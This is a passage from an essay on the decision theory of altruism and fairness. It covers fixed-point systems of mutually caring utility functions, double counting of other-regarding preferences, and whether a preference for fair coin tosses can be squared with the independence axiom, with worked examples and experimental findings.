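and the same for u₂ with the roles reversed. With personal scores of 10 and 4, Ana gets −6 and Marco gets −8. The numbers satisfy the equations, but they imply that Ana would be better off if she enjoyed her own life less. Pearce compared this with what would happen if the two reacted to each other. If x₁ fell by 1, Ana's utility would fall by 1, Marco's would fall by 2 in response, hers by a further 4, and so on without end. The algebra finds a fixed point, but the siblings could never get there by reacting to each other.

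To exclude such cases, Pearce limited how strongly one person's utility may affect another's, using a version of the Hawkins–Simon condition, which economists apply to industries that buy each other's products. An economy can't keep going if making a tonne of steel uses up more than a tonne of steel, counting the steel in the machines that dig the coal. Likewise, if Ana gains a unit of utility, the resulting gains to people who care about her must raise her own utility by less than another full unit. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied these systems using matrices with a dominant diagonal, which roughly means that, in suitable units, each person's own term outweighs all her concern for other people put together. He also extended the theory to infinitely many people, which is needed to model parents who care about children who care about their own children.

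For two people who wish each other well, the condition is just

ab < 1.

Only the product ab matters here. If we measured Marco's utility in units twice as large, his numbers would halve, a would double and b would halve, but ab would stay the same. This is useful because the siblings' preferences alone don't determine the units. Ana can even give Marco's utility a weight of 1.5, provided he gives hers a weight of 0.5. With the same personal scores as before, her utility is then 64 and his is 36.

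If two people hate each other, a and b are both negative, so ab is positive and again has to be below 1. But if Ana adores Marco and he detests her, ab is negative, and the equations have a single solution however strong the feelings are. With a = 2 and b = −2, for instance, she gets 3.6 and he gets −3.2. If the two reacted to each other in rounds, however, their scores would swing further and further from these values. The scores settle at the solution only if ab is also greater than −1.

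When the equations aren't linear, they can have no solution even if each person's influence on the other stays below one-for-one. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, each person's utility, when the other's utility u is zero or more, equals u + e^(−u), less a penalty for their own action. The term e^(−u) shrinks as the other gets happier, so each additional unit of the other's utility adds less than a unit to one's own. But the term is always positive, so if both people choose the action with no penalty, each has to be happier than the other, and there is again no solution. Capping each person's influence at a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99, would prevent this.

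Simon and colleagues, who write for analysts helping people with real decisions, think folding in will rarely fail. The usual ways of asking people for their weights make the weights on oneself and others sum to one, which rules out Pearce's runaway case. Folding in probably works for most siblings too. But we can't tell whether it works by looking at Ana alone, because even if her wish is clear and moderate, whether it yields a number depends on how strongly Marco feels about her.

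### Why lovers and enemies cannot have a prisoner's dilemma

Ray and Vohra proved that if people care about each other's utilities and nothing else about each other, then in well-behaved systems every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's action is the best one for her given what the others do. An equilibrium is Pareto optimal if no other combination of actions would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. So lovers can't be stuck in equilibrium each waiting for the other to cheer up, and enemies can't be stuck making themselves wretched out of spite, if other actions would leave both better off. The theorem holds for love, hate and any mixture of the two, including someone who wishes a rival well up to a point and then turns envious.

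"Well behaved" here means that the utilities have a unique solution for every combination of actions and stay bounded. Both conditions must still hold if we fix some people's utilities and solve for the rest. Each person's utility must also vary continuously with the others'.

Ray and Vohra explain roughly why the theorem is true. Ana's actions affect Marco only through her utility. When she has found her best action, her utility is flat, like the ground at the top of a hill, so a small change in what she does barely affects it and therefore barely affects him. At an equilibrium, then, nobody is harming anyone else in a way that a small change would fix. This argument is only suggestive because it leaves out large changes, but the full proof covers those too.

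The conditions do real work. In a story that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom, Hatfield and McCoy love whiskey and hate each other. Each man's utility is the amount he drinks, at most 1, minus twice the other's utility. The unique solution for Hatfield is

−⅓ × (his own whiskey) + ⅔ × (McCoy's whiskey),

and the same for McCoy with the names swapped. Each does best by not drinking, so both stay sober and get 0. If both drank their fill, each would get ⅓. The equilibrium is bad for both of them, but only because their hatred is too strong for the equations to be stable, and the solution is as absurd as Pearce's.

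The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Suppose the police hold Ana and Marco in separate cells, with these utilities (hers first):

| | Marco keeps quiet | Marco confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps quiet | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana confesses | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, so both confess and get 2 when they could have had 3. Ray and Vohra asked whether we can rewrite this so that each prisoner's utility depends on their own action and the other's utility. We need a rule Q for a prisoner who keeps quiet, with Q(3) = 3 and Q(4) = 1, and a rule C for one who confesses, with C(1) = 4 and C(2) = 2. Writing down two such rules is easy. The trouble comes when we ask them to be well behaved:

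1. When both confess, each has 2, and neither gains by switching to silence. Ray and Vohra prove that in a well-behaved system, a switch that doesn't pay also wouldn't seem to pay to someone who ignored its effect on the other person's utility. So Q(2) is at most 2.
2. Since utilities don't explode, Q(u) must be greater than u when u is far below zero.
3. If Q has no jumps, it must therefore equal its own input at some number e that is no higher than 2.
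4. But then, when both keep quiet, e for each prisoner satisfies the equations just as well as 3 for each. The solution is not unique, so the system was not well behaved after all.

We can restore uniqueness by allowing jumps in utility. In Ray and Vohra's example, a silent prisoner's utility falls from 3 to 0 as the other prisoner's rises from 3 to 4.5, then jumps to 4.5 once the other's exceeds 4.5. It is hard to imagine anyone with feelings like that. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Ana minds Marco's confession because it lengthens her sentence, not because of how happy it makes him.

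In Ray and Vohra's model, nothing Ana does for herself takes anything away from Marco, except through how he feels about her. Ray and Vohra don't suggest that most situations are like this, and Ana's family's isn't, because their grandmother left only one house. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* has a Romeo and Juliet who love spaghetti and each other, and as Ray and Vohra note, lovers who must share a fixed supply can still face a conflict. Suppose Ana and Marco divide 14 units between them and each counts the other's utility at half weight. Ana's utility is then (7 + 0.5·x₁)/0.75, where x₁ is her share. Her utility rises with her share and Marco's rises with his, so each wants the larger share even though they love each other.

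Heifetz and colleagues explain in the same way older results showing that even purely loving people can end up with inefficient outcomes when they give each other gifts or divide a cake between generations. In those cases, one person's action directly changes what another can have. Mutual affection may therefore not settle a dispute about a house, even if it fits into everyone's utility function.

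### Altruism without a scale

Every equation so far has used numbers for how satisfied Marco is, and those numbers are partly arbitrary. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) illustrate the problem this causes with a small example in *On pure altruism*. A parent must choose between option 0 and option 1. She adds each option's number to her child's utility from it and picks the option with the higher total. The child prefers option 0. If we represent this preference with utilities of 0 for option 0 and −½ for option 1, the totals are 0 and ½, so the parent picks option 1. If we instead give option 1 a utility of −2, its total is −1, so she picks option 0. Her choice changes even though her rule and the child's preference stay the same.

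Dziewulski and Woźny avoid this by leaving out utilities. They represent an altruist as a function that takes the other person's preferences and returns her own. For example, Ana's ranking of the options can depend on Marco's. At one extreme, a conformist adopts whatever ranking the other person has. At another, an egocentric's ranking never changes. A contrarian always reverses the other person's ranking.

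They concentrate on "anchored" functions, in which a person has a fixed set of core preferences that she follows whenever the other person is indifferent. If Marco doesn't care whether they sell the house or rent it out, Ana chooses as she would if he didn't exist. Her core preferences play the same role as x₁ in the equations, but anyone could in principle discover them from her choices.

Suppose Ana's core preferences rank keeping the house first, renting it out second and selling it third, while Marco's rank renting first, selling second and keeping third. Under the Borda rule, Ana gives each option 3, 2 or 1 points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. Renting gets 5, keeping gets 4 and selling gets 3. So when she deals with Marco, she prefers renting to keeping, although on her own she would rather keep. Using the rule still means deciding to treat every step in a ranking as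 equally large, but it doesn't require measuring how much anyone enjoys anything.

Dziewulski and Woźny count one person as more altruistic than another if the other party would always prefer her choices, whatever that party's preferences. A person is altruistic if she is more altruistic than an egocentric with the same core preferences. Their main result is that being altruistic is equivalent to obeying the Pareto principle. If Ana's core preferences and Marco's preferences both favour one option over another, she must favour it too. When they conflict, she can go either way. Many people will find this definition undemanding, since an altruist may side with herself in every conflict and the egocentric also qualifies. The definition does exclude some people who only look generous. For example, if receiving a large gift makes Marco feel guilty, someone who wants to hurt him may give him more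 than a kind person would.

In this model, Ana has a rule that produces rankings instead of a single ranking, and the rule looks rather like the higher level of values that the common argument was meant to do without. A defender of folding in can reply that if histories include what Marco wants, the rule's output is just part of her ranking of histories. That is correct, but the rule gives only Ana's ranking of the options when Marco wants to teach and her ranking when he wants to run a restaurant. It leaves open whether she would rather he wanted one or the other, and a single utility function over all histories has to specify that too. For someone who simply wants her brother to get what he wants, the rule may be the more accurate description.

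Dziewulski and Woźny's approach also avoids circularity only because the child's preferences are fixed before the parent responds. They leave cases in which both respond to each other for later work. They do consider chains in which Ana responds to Marco, who has already adapted his preferences to Inês's. If Ana and Marco are both altruists with the same core preferences, Ana's resulting preferences are still altruistic towards Inês, but this need not hold if their core preferences differ.

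### Counting the same wish twice

When Marco enjoys his dinner, Ana is pleased, which pleases Marco, which pleases Ana again. The decision analysts David Bell and Ralph Keeney objected that this counts the dinner more than once. They argued that an altruist should include only the benefit other people get from their own outcomes, not the pleasure they take in the altruist's. Simon and colleagues answer that we don't have to add up each round of pleasure, because we can solve for the utilities directly, as we did for the siblings.

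The sum is finite, but the echoes still affect it. Ana and Marco's personal scores added up to 14, and their utilities added up to 28. In this case the doubling does no harm, because it applies to both of them equally, and it doesn't make them agree about everything. Simon and colleagues use a version in which each person's weights sum to one. If Ana and Marco each give half the weight to their own outcome and half to the other's overall value, Ana ends up with ⅔ of her own outcome plus ⅓ of his, so she favours herself by two to one even though she meant to split her concern equally.

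The doubling does matter when some people are more generous than others. The online discussion that introduced Avery and Briar also has five siblings, named Primus, Secundus, Tertius, Quartus and Quintus. Each counts each of the others' utilities at 0.1, except for Primus, who counts them at 0.2. Write T for the total of all five utilities. An ordinary sibling's utility is u = x + 0.1·(T − u), which gives u = (x + 0.1T)/1.1. For Primus the same steps give u = (x + 0.2T)/1.2. Adding up all five and solving for T, we get

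T = (55/31)·x(Primus) + (60/31)·(the sum of the other four x's).

A unit of personal satisfaction adds about 1.77 to the family's total utility if it goes to Primus and about 1.94 if it goes to anyone else. If the family has one treat, worth one unit to whoever eats it, and wants the highest total, it will never give the treat to Primus. The others also care slightly less about his treats than about one another's. Secundus's utility rises by about 0.16 if Primus gets the treat and by about 0.18 if Tertius does. A perfectly selfish sibling would do best of all, since he would get help from everyone without giving any.

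The participant who invented the siblings thought it wrong to penalise Primus for being kind, and suggested that each person's concern for others should extend only to their personal preferences. A commenter objected that this doesn't respect what people want. If you care about your friend's preferences, and she cares about her children, then you have a reason to care about her children, and the fixed point includes this indirect concern. The commenter also denied that Primus is treated unjustly, because he gets more out of his siblings' good luck than they do. When Tertius eats the treat, Primus gains about 0.32 and Secundus only 0.18, so it makes sense for a family that wants to satisfy everyone to give the treat to one of the others. If this encourages people to be selfish, the commenter added, that is a problem with how the family makes decisions and doesn't show that the family has misdescribed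 what anyone wants.

The proposed remedy doesn't fully work. If the siblings keep the same weights but apply them only to personal preferences, Secundus does care equally about Primus's treats and Tertius's. But a unit for Primus adds 1 to his own utility and 0.1 to that of each of the other four, for a total of 1.4. A unit for Secundus adds 1 to his own utility, 0.2 to Primus's and 0.1 to that of each of the other three, for a total of 1.5, so Primus still gets less weight. To weight everyone equally, the family would have to leave preferences about other people out of the total and add up only the x's.

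Some philosophers and economists have recommended leaving preferences about other people out of public decisions. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that if the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from those of his admirers, and the theatregoers no longer count as equals. The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded only hostile preferences, such as envy and sadism. He thought our duty to help others rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. He later excluded friendly preferences about others too, since counting them would give extra weight to people with many friends.

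Leaving out people's preferences about each other's welfare can mean overruling everybody. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* describes two parents considering an expensive toy for their child. The toy would add 10 to the child's welfare, and paying for it would take 9 from each parent's. Each parent cares about the child's welfare as much as their own, but not about the other parent's. Each parent therefore sees a net gain of 10 − 9 = 1, and all three want the toy. But their total personal welfare would change by 10 − 9 − 9 = −8, so a planner who counts only personal welfare would refuse to let them buy it.

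The primer sides with the planner and leaves the reader to complete a more striking example. Suppose ten relatives each give up one unit of welfare so that Marco can gain one. If each relative cares about Marco as much as about herself, she breaks even. If Marco cares about each relative a tenth as much as about himself, he breaks even too. Everyone is indifferent to the arrangement, although it destroys nine units of welfare. The primer uses such a case against Harsanyi's theorem about combining preferences, which assumes that society should be indifferent if everyone in it is.

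In the toy example, one could equally conclude that the parents know what they are giving up for their child, and that the planner is wrong to count it as a loss. Which answer is better depends on what the total is for. Someone dividing up treats or public money has good reason to make sure that popular people don't get more just for being popular. But finding out what a family would agree to requires taking the parents' love for their child into account. In either case, double counting begins only when somebody adds different people's utilities together. Ana's own utility function can include everything Marco wants, including his wishes for her, without giving anyone more than their share.

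### Wanting to be badly off

A circle can arise from one person's desires alone. The philosopher Ben Bradley described this problem for theories, such as Heathwood's, on which your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. Suppose Tomás wants an apple, with a strength of 5, and doesn't get it. He also wants to be badly off, with a strength of 10. Say that his welfare is the strength of his satisfied desires minus the strength of his frustrated ones, and that he is badly off if the result is below zero.

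If Tomás is badly off, his stronger desire is satisfied and his welfare is 10 − 5 = 5, so he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, both of his desires are frustrated and his welfare is −15, so he is badly off. His case therefore has no fixed point, like that of Pearce's two people who must each be happier than the other.

The gap opens because his stronger desire flips from fully frustrated to fully satisfied at zero. Suppose instead that he can get what he wants by degrees, so that the worse off he is, the more satisfied the desire becomes. Let it contribute −w to his welfare w, up to a limit of 10 in either direction. Then

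w = −5 − w,

which gives w = −2.5. Tomás is mildly badly off, and he takes a mild satisfaction in it that makes up for half of the missing apple. As with the prisoners, it makes a great difference whether utilities can jump.

Most people who want to be badly off don't need this repair, because they want something more specific. A penitent may want to be cold, hungry and in pain, and a utility function can rank histories by how cold, hungry and in pain he is. The circle appears only if he wants his desires, including this one, to go unsatisfied.

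## Can a preference for a fair lottery be a preference about outcomes?

Ana also wants her family to settle the dispute over their grandmother's house fairly. This is a procedural preference, a preference about how people reach a result rather than which result they reach. Procedures are usually hard to separate from results, because a family that hears everyone out may decide differently from one in which the eldest uncle decides alone. Coin tosses are easier to study, because if two cousins have equally good claims to the house, one of them will get it whether or not the family tosses a coin. Anyone who insists on the toss therefore seems to value the procedure itself.

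*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967) used a case of this kind against John Harsanyi, who had argued for utilitarianism from the assumption that a social planner's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) illustrates the case with a donor kidney and two patients who have equal claims to it. The planner thinks it would be equally good for either patient to get the kidney, and she can either toss a coin or give it to the first patient.

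| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for it | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 2 gets the kidney |
| Don't toss | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 1 gets the kidney |

If the coin lands heads, the two rows have the same result. If it lands tails, they have different results that the planner considers equally good. A principle that Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance implies that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however things turn out, so the planner should not care whether she tosses the coin. Diamond thought that she should care, because only the toss gives the other patient a "fair shake".

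The best-known version is more domestic. In Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a mother has two children, Abigail and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Since she is indifferent between the children, any utility function on "who gets it" must give both results the same number, k. Then

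utility of giving the treat to either child = k
expected utility of the toss = ½k + ½k = k.

So the function makes her indifferent between tossing the coin and simply choosing a child, whatever k is. Letting her have a favourite doesn't make her prefer the toss either, because its expected utility is an average of the utilities of the two outcomes and can't exceed the higher one. If Abigail getting the treat has a utility of 10 and Ben getting it has a utility of 9, the toss has an expected utility of 9.5, which is less than the 10 from giving it to Abigail.

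She violates the independence axiom, which applies to indifference as well as to preference. She is indifferent between "Abigail gets it" and "Ben gets it". Mixing each of these half and half with "Ben gets it" gives a coin toss in the first case and Ben for certain in the second, so by independence she should be indifferent between those too.

Her preferences are otherwise orderly. If p is Abigail's chance of getting the treat, the function 4p(1 − p) could represent them. It assigns 0 to handing the treat directly to either child, 0.84 to a 70–30 lottery, and 1 to a fair toss. So we can assign numbers to her options, but not by averaging the utilities of the two results.

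### "You had your chance"

The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells what happens next. Ben pouts, then argues that his mother should toss again by her own standards, because she has just shown that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She tells him that he had his chance.

She has good reason to resist, because Ben's argument would work just as well after every later toss, and nobody would ever eat the treat. Even one extra toss would spoil the fairness she wanted. If she tosses again only when Ben loses, his overall chance of winning is

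½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Decision theorists have used stories like this to defend independence, arguing that people who violate it will make plans they later want to abandon, and that others can exploit this. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina replied that the argument is circular because it assumes that once the coin has landed, the mother should consider only what can still happen. (Economists call this assumption consequentialism, although it is much narrower than the moral theory of that name.) Independence is the idea that what happens in one branch of a lottery shouldn't affect how we rank the possibilities in another. Someone who rejects that idea before the toss has no reason to accept it afterwards, so the mother can still count Ben's real chance of winning after he has lost.

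*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) also argues that these sequences of choices don't show that such preferences are irrational. If a person values certain gambles in their own right, the results alone can't show that she did badly.

However, the mother's answer commits her to caring about how Abigail came to have the treat. She would give it to Abigail after a toss but not without one, even though the same child eats the same treat in both cases.

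### Putting the toss into the outcome

One response to Diamond is to say that the example has four outcomes. John Broome took this view in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Bradley and Stefánsson describe it as common. If fairness is a benefit of the lottery, a full description of the lottery's outcomes should mention it, just as we would distinguish getting a kidney honestly from getting it dishonestly.

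| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss | 1 |
| Ben gets the treat after a fair toss | 1 |
| Abigail gets the treat without a toss | 0 |
| Ben gets the treat without a toss | 0 |

The toss now has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and giving the treat to either child without a toss has a utility of 0. Preferring the toss doesn't violate independence, because mixing "Abigail gets it without a toss" with "Ben gets it without a toss" doesn't produce a fair toss. Ben's argument for another toss no longer works either. Once Abigail has won, giving her the treat has a utility of 1, and the mother can rank tossing again lower because it would set aside a fair result.

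Broome allows us to split an outcome only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one version to the other, and his theory of fairness explains why a toss makes such a difference. On this theory, fairness concerns people's claims to a good. For equal claims, *Treating Broome Fairly* reduces the theory to the principle "Treat equal claims equally." Whether Ben was treated fairly therefore depends on how his mother treated Abigail.

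Broome thinks that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, as Kirkpatrick and Eastwood explain in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths* (2014). If the mother had a bag of sweets, she could give each child half. With one treat she can't, but she can give each child a 50% chance of getting it, as a substitute for half the treat. If Ben's claim were twice as strong as Abigail's, perhaps because she had the last treat, he should get a two-thirds chance. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue against the theory, which requires us to put numbers on the strength of claims. A parent can often tell that one child's claim is stronger, but few could say that it was twice as strong.

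For Broome, fairness is one good among others and can lose to them. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that we should save the five anyway because doing so is so much better. With fairness in the outcomes, this is an ordinary calculation. Let each life saved count for 1, and let f be the value of having treated everyone fairly. Then

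save the five = 5
toss a coin = ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 + f = 3 + f.

We should toss only if fairness is worth more than two lives, and Broome's conclusion implies that it isn't. Someone who treats a fair toss as an absolute requirement would need a much larger f, or no f.

### Winning a fair toss for certain

The standard theorems about expected utility apply only if the person has preferences over every lottery we can build from the outcomes, so each outcome must be available with every probability, including certainty. We can imagine this for treats, kidneys and holidays. But one of the mother's outcomes is now "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss", and she can't have that for certain, because the toss wasn't fair if Abigail was bound to get the treat. For the same reason, she can't have a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" and a 10 per cent chance of "Ben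 gets it after a fair toss".

Leonard Savage's version of the theory has the same problem. In it, an option assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and every possible assignment counts as an option, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. One such option would have Abigail win a fair toss if the coin landed heads and win the same toss if it landed tails.

The impossible lotteries matter because we need them to determine the numbers. We could find Bangkok's utility by offering it to Ana for certain, but we can't offer the mother "Abigail wins a fair toss" for certain. Before the toss, the two fair outcomes are always equally likely. Her choices then tell us only what their utilities add up to. Instead of 1 and 1, we could write 5 for Abigail and −3 for Ben, and the toss would still be worth

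½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1.

These numbers fit her choices before the toss exactly as well, but they describe a mother who is desperate for Abigail to win.

We could ask the mother to imagine the missing lotteries, as James Dreier wanted to ask Maurice about staying at home without the cowardice. Maurice only had to imagine a situation that nobody could offer him, but the mother would have to imagine a fair toss that only one child could win, and she could reasonably answer that no such toss can exist.

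Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem, because in it people rank propositions, roughly as they would rank pieces of news. The mother can consider how welcome it would be to learn that Abigail had won a fair toss, without having to imagine that this result was certain in advance. She never has to assign a proposition a probability other than the one she thinks it has. Broome has reworked Harsanyi's proof in this framework, which he describes as more general than the one Harsanyi used, but preferences usually determine utilities less precisely in Jeffrey's framework.

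Bradley and Stefánsson extend the framework by adding propositions about chances to the things people have preferences about. A planner can then value Ben's having had a chance in the same way she values his having a treat. Stefánsson (2015) also includes facts about what would have happened otherwise, so that the value of an actual outcome can depend on what could have been. This is close to how people talk about fair lotteries, where Ben's consolation for losing is that he could have won.

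Adding chances to outcomes makes it much easier to represent fairness, but it also makes it easier to represent everything else. Suppose V is any rule at all for assigning numbers to lotteries. Describe each prize as "this prize, won in lottery L", and give every prize in L a utility of V(L). The expected utility of L is then an average of identical numbers, so

expected utility of L = V(L).

This works for the mother's 4p(1 − p), but it works equally well for someone who likes only lotteries with an odd number of tickets. If outcomes may include everything about the lottery, independence rules out nothing, and we again need some view about which features are worth caring about.

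### Does the toss matter if nobody knows about it?

Harsanyi responded to Diamond by denying that lotteries have any moral value in themselves. They can still be useful, since a toss might stop Ben from sulking, protect the mother from accusations of favouritism, or keep her from favouring one child without realising it. These are all effects of the toss, so a utilitarian can count them without breaking any axioms.

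This response also avoids the impossible lotteries. If the mother only wants to prevent sulking, the outcome she values is "Abigail gets the treat and Ben accepts it". She can guarantee this by secretly using a two-headed coin. If she would be just as happy doing that, Harsanyi has described her correctly. But if she thinks it would cheat Ben even though he would never find out, she also cares about whether he really had a chance.

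Someone on Harsanyi's side could ask the mother why she needs a coin at all. Abigail may have reached the kitchen first, or been born first, by pure chance. If it is enough that Ben could have been the lucky one, the mother could point to luck the children have already had. She would probably answer that she has to give them equal chances herself, because she is the one deciding between their claims. That is a sensible answer, but it concerns what she owes her children, and that is harder to express as a feature of the outcome.

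### Keeping the outcomes simple and giving up independence

Other theorists accept that the mother breaks independence and look for a better formula. In 1992, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed that a planner's welfare function should be quadratic in people's expected utilities. The simplest example multiplies Abigail's chance by Ben's. A fair toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼, while giving the treat to either child scores 1 × 0 = 0. The outcomes are still "Abigail gets it" and "Ben gets it", and the fairness is in the rule that combines the children's chances.

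We could also keep adding up what people get but change how we value their chances. Suppose that getting the kidney is worth 1 to each patient, and that a half chance of it is worth 0.6. A toss then gives the patients 1.2 between them, which is more than the 1 they get if the planner just picks someone. Bradley and Stefánsson find that rank-dependent utility theory, the most widely defended family of rival theories of risk, can support this only under rather specific assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to the patients'. If patients dislike risk in the usual way, a half chance is worth less than 0.5 to each of them, so the toss is worth less in total than just picking someone.

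Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, risk preferences and independence*, show that even a slight concern for fairness can conflict with the independence axiom. Suppose you are dividing money with a stranger, and you find 8 for you and 5 for them at least as good as 7 each. Now suppose your division takes effect only if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, you get 1,000 and the stranger gets nothing. You now strictly prefer 7 each on tails, because the stranger does so badly on heads. This seems like ordinary decency, but it violates independence, since adding the same heads result to both options reversed your preference. Fudenberg and Levine note that five leading economic theories of fairness can't allow for this preference if we extend them to lotteries by taking expected utilities.

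A natural fix is to apply those theories to each person's expected income. This captures ex ante fairness (fairness in people's chances before the draw) but ignores ex post fairness (fairness in what they end up with). Suppose one coin toss gives you and the stranger either 1 each or nothing, while another gives 1 to one of you and nothing to the other. Each person's expected income is ½ in both tosses, so a rule based on expected income ranks them equally, though many people would prefer the toss that gives both people the same amount. Fudenberg and Levine prove that a rule can account for both kinds of fairness only if your attitude to gambles with your own money depends on how the stranger's outcomes are correlated with yours.

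Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, accepts this and gives a formula with both kinds of fairness. Two brothers love football, and one of them finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. For any division in which he gets x₁ and his brother gets x₂, his utility is

U = x₁ − α·max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β·max(x₁ − x₂, 0),

where α measures his envy when he is behind and β his guilt when he is ahead. The value of a lottery is then

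V = δ·U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ)·(expected value of U),

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to equal chances relative to equal results. Say that α is 0.9, β is 0.7 and the ticket is worth 1. Keeping it gives him 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If his brother went instead, he would get −0.9. When δ is 0, a coin toss is worth the average of these, −0.3, so he keeps the ticket. When δ is 0.8, the toss is worth

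0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.34,

so he offers to toss. He switches when δ passes 0.75.

Saito requires independence only when we mix lotteries with an outcome that gives everyone the same amount, because such a mixture can't change who is ahead in expectation. This weaker requirement is enough for him to prove that anyone who satisfies his axioms has preferences of this form. The formula still fits the brother's concern for fairness into one present function, but that function is not an expected utility function.

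### A couple who remember California

Scott Garrabrant has argued that rationality does not require the independence axiom, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* rebuilds his theory from small pieces. A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions that jointly determine its choices. It evaluates an option by taking the geometric average of the option's expected utilities under these functions. With two equally important functions, this average is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities, so it ranks options in the same order as the product does.

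Garrabrant's example is a married couple who make decisions as one agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which would suit him far better than either city and Alice about as well as Boston. They decide that if he doesn't get the job, they will move to Atlanta. The following invented scores produce this pattern.

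| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.516 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but an 80 per cent chance of moving to California reverses their preference about where to go otherwise, which violates independence. If the California job falls through, somebody might offer to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because the plan as a whole favoured Bob and it is fair for Alice to do well in the cases where he is unlucky. Like Machina's mother, they still take into account a possibility that is over. Garrabrant thinks a single person can reasonably treat their own different kinds of preference the same way. Whether such a rule is a good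 way for separate people to bargain is a different question.

One critic replied that the couple could keep independence by folding the job offer into the outcome and ranking "Atlanta, after no offer" above "Boston, after no offer". Folding in the offer alone isn't enough, because their ranking of the cities after no offer depends on how likely the offer was. If Bob's chance of the job had been 1 per cent instead of 80, the product would be about 0.31 for the plan with Atlanta and 0.35 for the plan with Boston, so they would choose Boston. To reproduce their choices, the outcome has to include the probability of the offer, which again requires the impossible lotteries.

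Multiplication also has the unattractive result of scoring an unfairly given treat the same as no treat. If the mother gives Abigail the treat without a toss, the product is 1 × 0 = 0, and if she throws the treat away, it is 0 × 0 = 0. The rule correctly ranks a fair toss above both. Assigning a small positive score to a child who gets nothing would solve the problem, but someone would have to choose that score.

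### What people do with lottery tickets

Experimenters have often found that people care about fair chances. In 2005, Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels reported that people accept an unequal result more readily from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. In 2013, Michelle Brock, Andreas Lange and Erkut Ozbay had people share money with others under risk, and found that neither concern for chances nor concern for results could by itself explain how they shared it. In an experiment that Saito describes, Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni let 60 people keep one euro, give it to the Red Cross, or leave the choice to a 50-50 lottery, and a quarter chose the lottery.

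A preference for lotteries conflicts with expected utility theory only if it is strict. If the mother didn't care which child got the treat, she might toss a coin just to get the decision over with. Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people's preference is strict in a series of experiments with 702 subjects. In each task, a computer divided ten lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the subject then divided ten more. The family with the winning ticket out of the 20 received a $10 donation. If the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B, most subjects gave two to A and eight to B, so that each family had ten.

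In one version, the experimenters then offered to increase the prize if the subject moved all her tickets to the family she had given fewer. A subject who was indifferent about which family won should have accepted any increase. But subjects refused an extra 10 cents in 75 per cent of the tasks and an extra $5, which would have raised the prize by half, in 47 per cent. This shows that many subjects had a strict preference about the families' chances.

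The experiment also tested Ben's argument. After subjects had divided their tickets, the experimenters sometimes told them that the winning ticket was one of theirs, without saying which, and let them divide their ten tickets again. In the example, family A now had two of the ten tickets that could still win, and B had eight. The most common response by far was to change this to five each. In the four main groups, which had 239 subjects in total, 44 per cent of decisions equalised the total chances at the start and then equalised the remaining chances later, which is like letting Ben toss again. In only 17 per cent did the subject equalise the total chances and then leave them alone, as Machina's mother would.

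A plan to redivide the tickets in this way changes the chances that the first division was supposed to equalise. Family A wins outright if the ticket is one of the computer's eight, and it has an even chance if the ticket is one of the subject's ten. Its overall chance is therefore

8/20 + ½ × 10/20 = 65 per cent.

If subjects wanted the families to have equal chances overall, they should have wanted to stop themselves making the change. Andreoni and colleagues gave another 72 subjects that option. In 41 per cent of cases they chose to give up the opportunity to revise, and in 30 per cent they insisted on keeping it. But the wish to give up the opportunity was strongest among people who had split their tickets five and five from the start and so had little to revise. These subjects may just have wanted to avoid answering the same question twice. Many subjects also gave instructions in advance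 to even out their tickets if one of them turned out to be the winner.

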